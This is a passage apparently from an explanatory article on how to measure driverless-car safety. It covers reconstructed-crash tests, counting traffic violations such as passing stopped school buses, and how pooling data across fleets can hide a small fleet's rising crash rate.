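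The result holds on the road only if the simulation is accurate and the selected crashes resemble those the cars will face. Most collections of serious crashes come from human drivers, so they include many cases of speeding and drunk driving but none in which a driverless car responds wrongly to a school bus or moves off with a pedestrian underneath. Software could improve steadily when tested on these crashes while developing new faults that they don't reveal.

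The floor effect can also recur in tests on reconstructed crashes. In Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it. No later version can do better on that part of the test, so a company has to add harder cases to measure further improvement. To compare versions, it then has to run the old software on the new cases too.

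### Counting traffic violations

A fleet can break traffic rules without hitting anyone, and Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's crash data incomplete. Violations have the advantage of a natural denominator, the number of times the rule applied. If the old software wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 100 and the new software one in 200, about 4,600 encounters with each version would be enough to show the difference. Engineers can stage many of these encounters on a test track.

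Measuring safety by counting violations assumes that breaking a rule is a good sign of danger, which is truer of some rules than of others. Passing a loading school bus is dangerous. Crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room may be safer than staying in the lane, so software that stopped crossing the line would commit fewer violations but might cause more harm. A fleet can also reduce its violations by driving timidly and blocking traffic. The count has to come from the cars' own recordings rather than tickets.

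### Pooling fleets

Several companies pooling their data would reach 46 serious crashes sooner than one company alone. Waymo points out that researchers have long combined data from different manufacturers to evaluate features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling works well when the products do similar things and the question is whether the technology helps on average. But driverless systems differ from one another more than emergency braking systems do, and a large fleet's results can mask a small fleet's in the pooled data.

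Suppose a large fleet drives 90 million miles in each of two periods, and its crash rate falls from 1 per million miles to 0.5. A small fleet drives 10 million miles in each period, and its rate rises from 1 to 3. Their combined crashes fall from 100 to 75, a 25% improvement, even though the small fleet's rate has tripled. Publishing each fleet's figures beside the total would show the difference, but that requires every operator to disclose its miles, and among American robotaxi companies only Waymo does.
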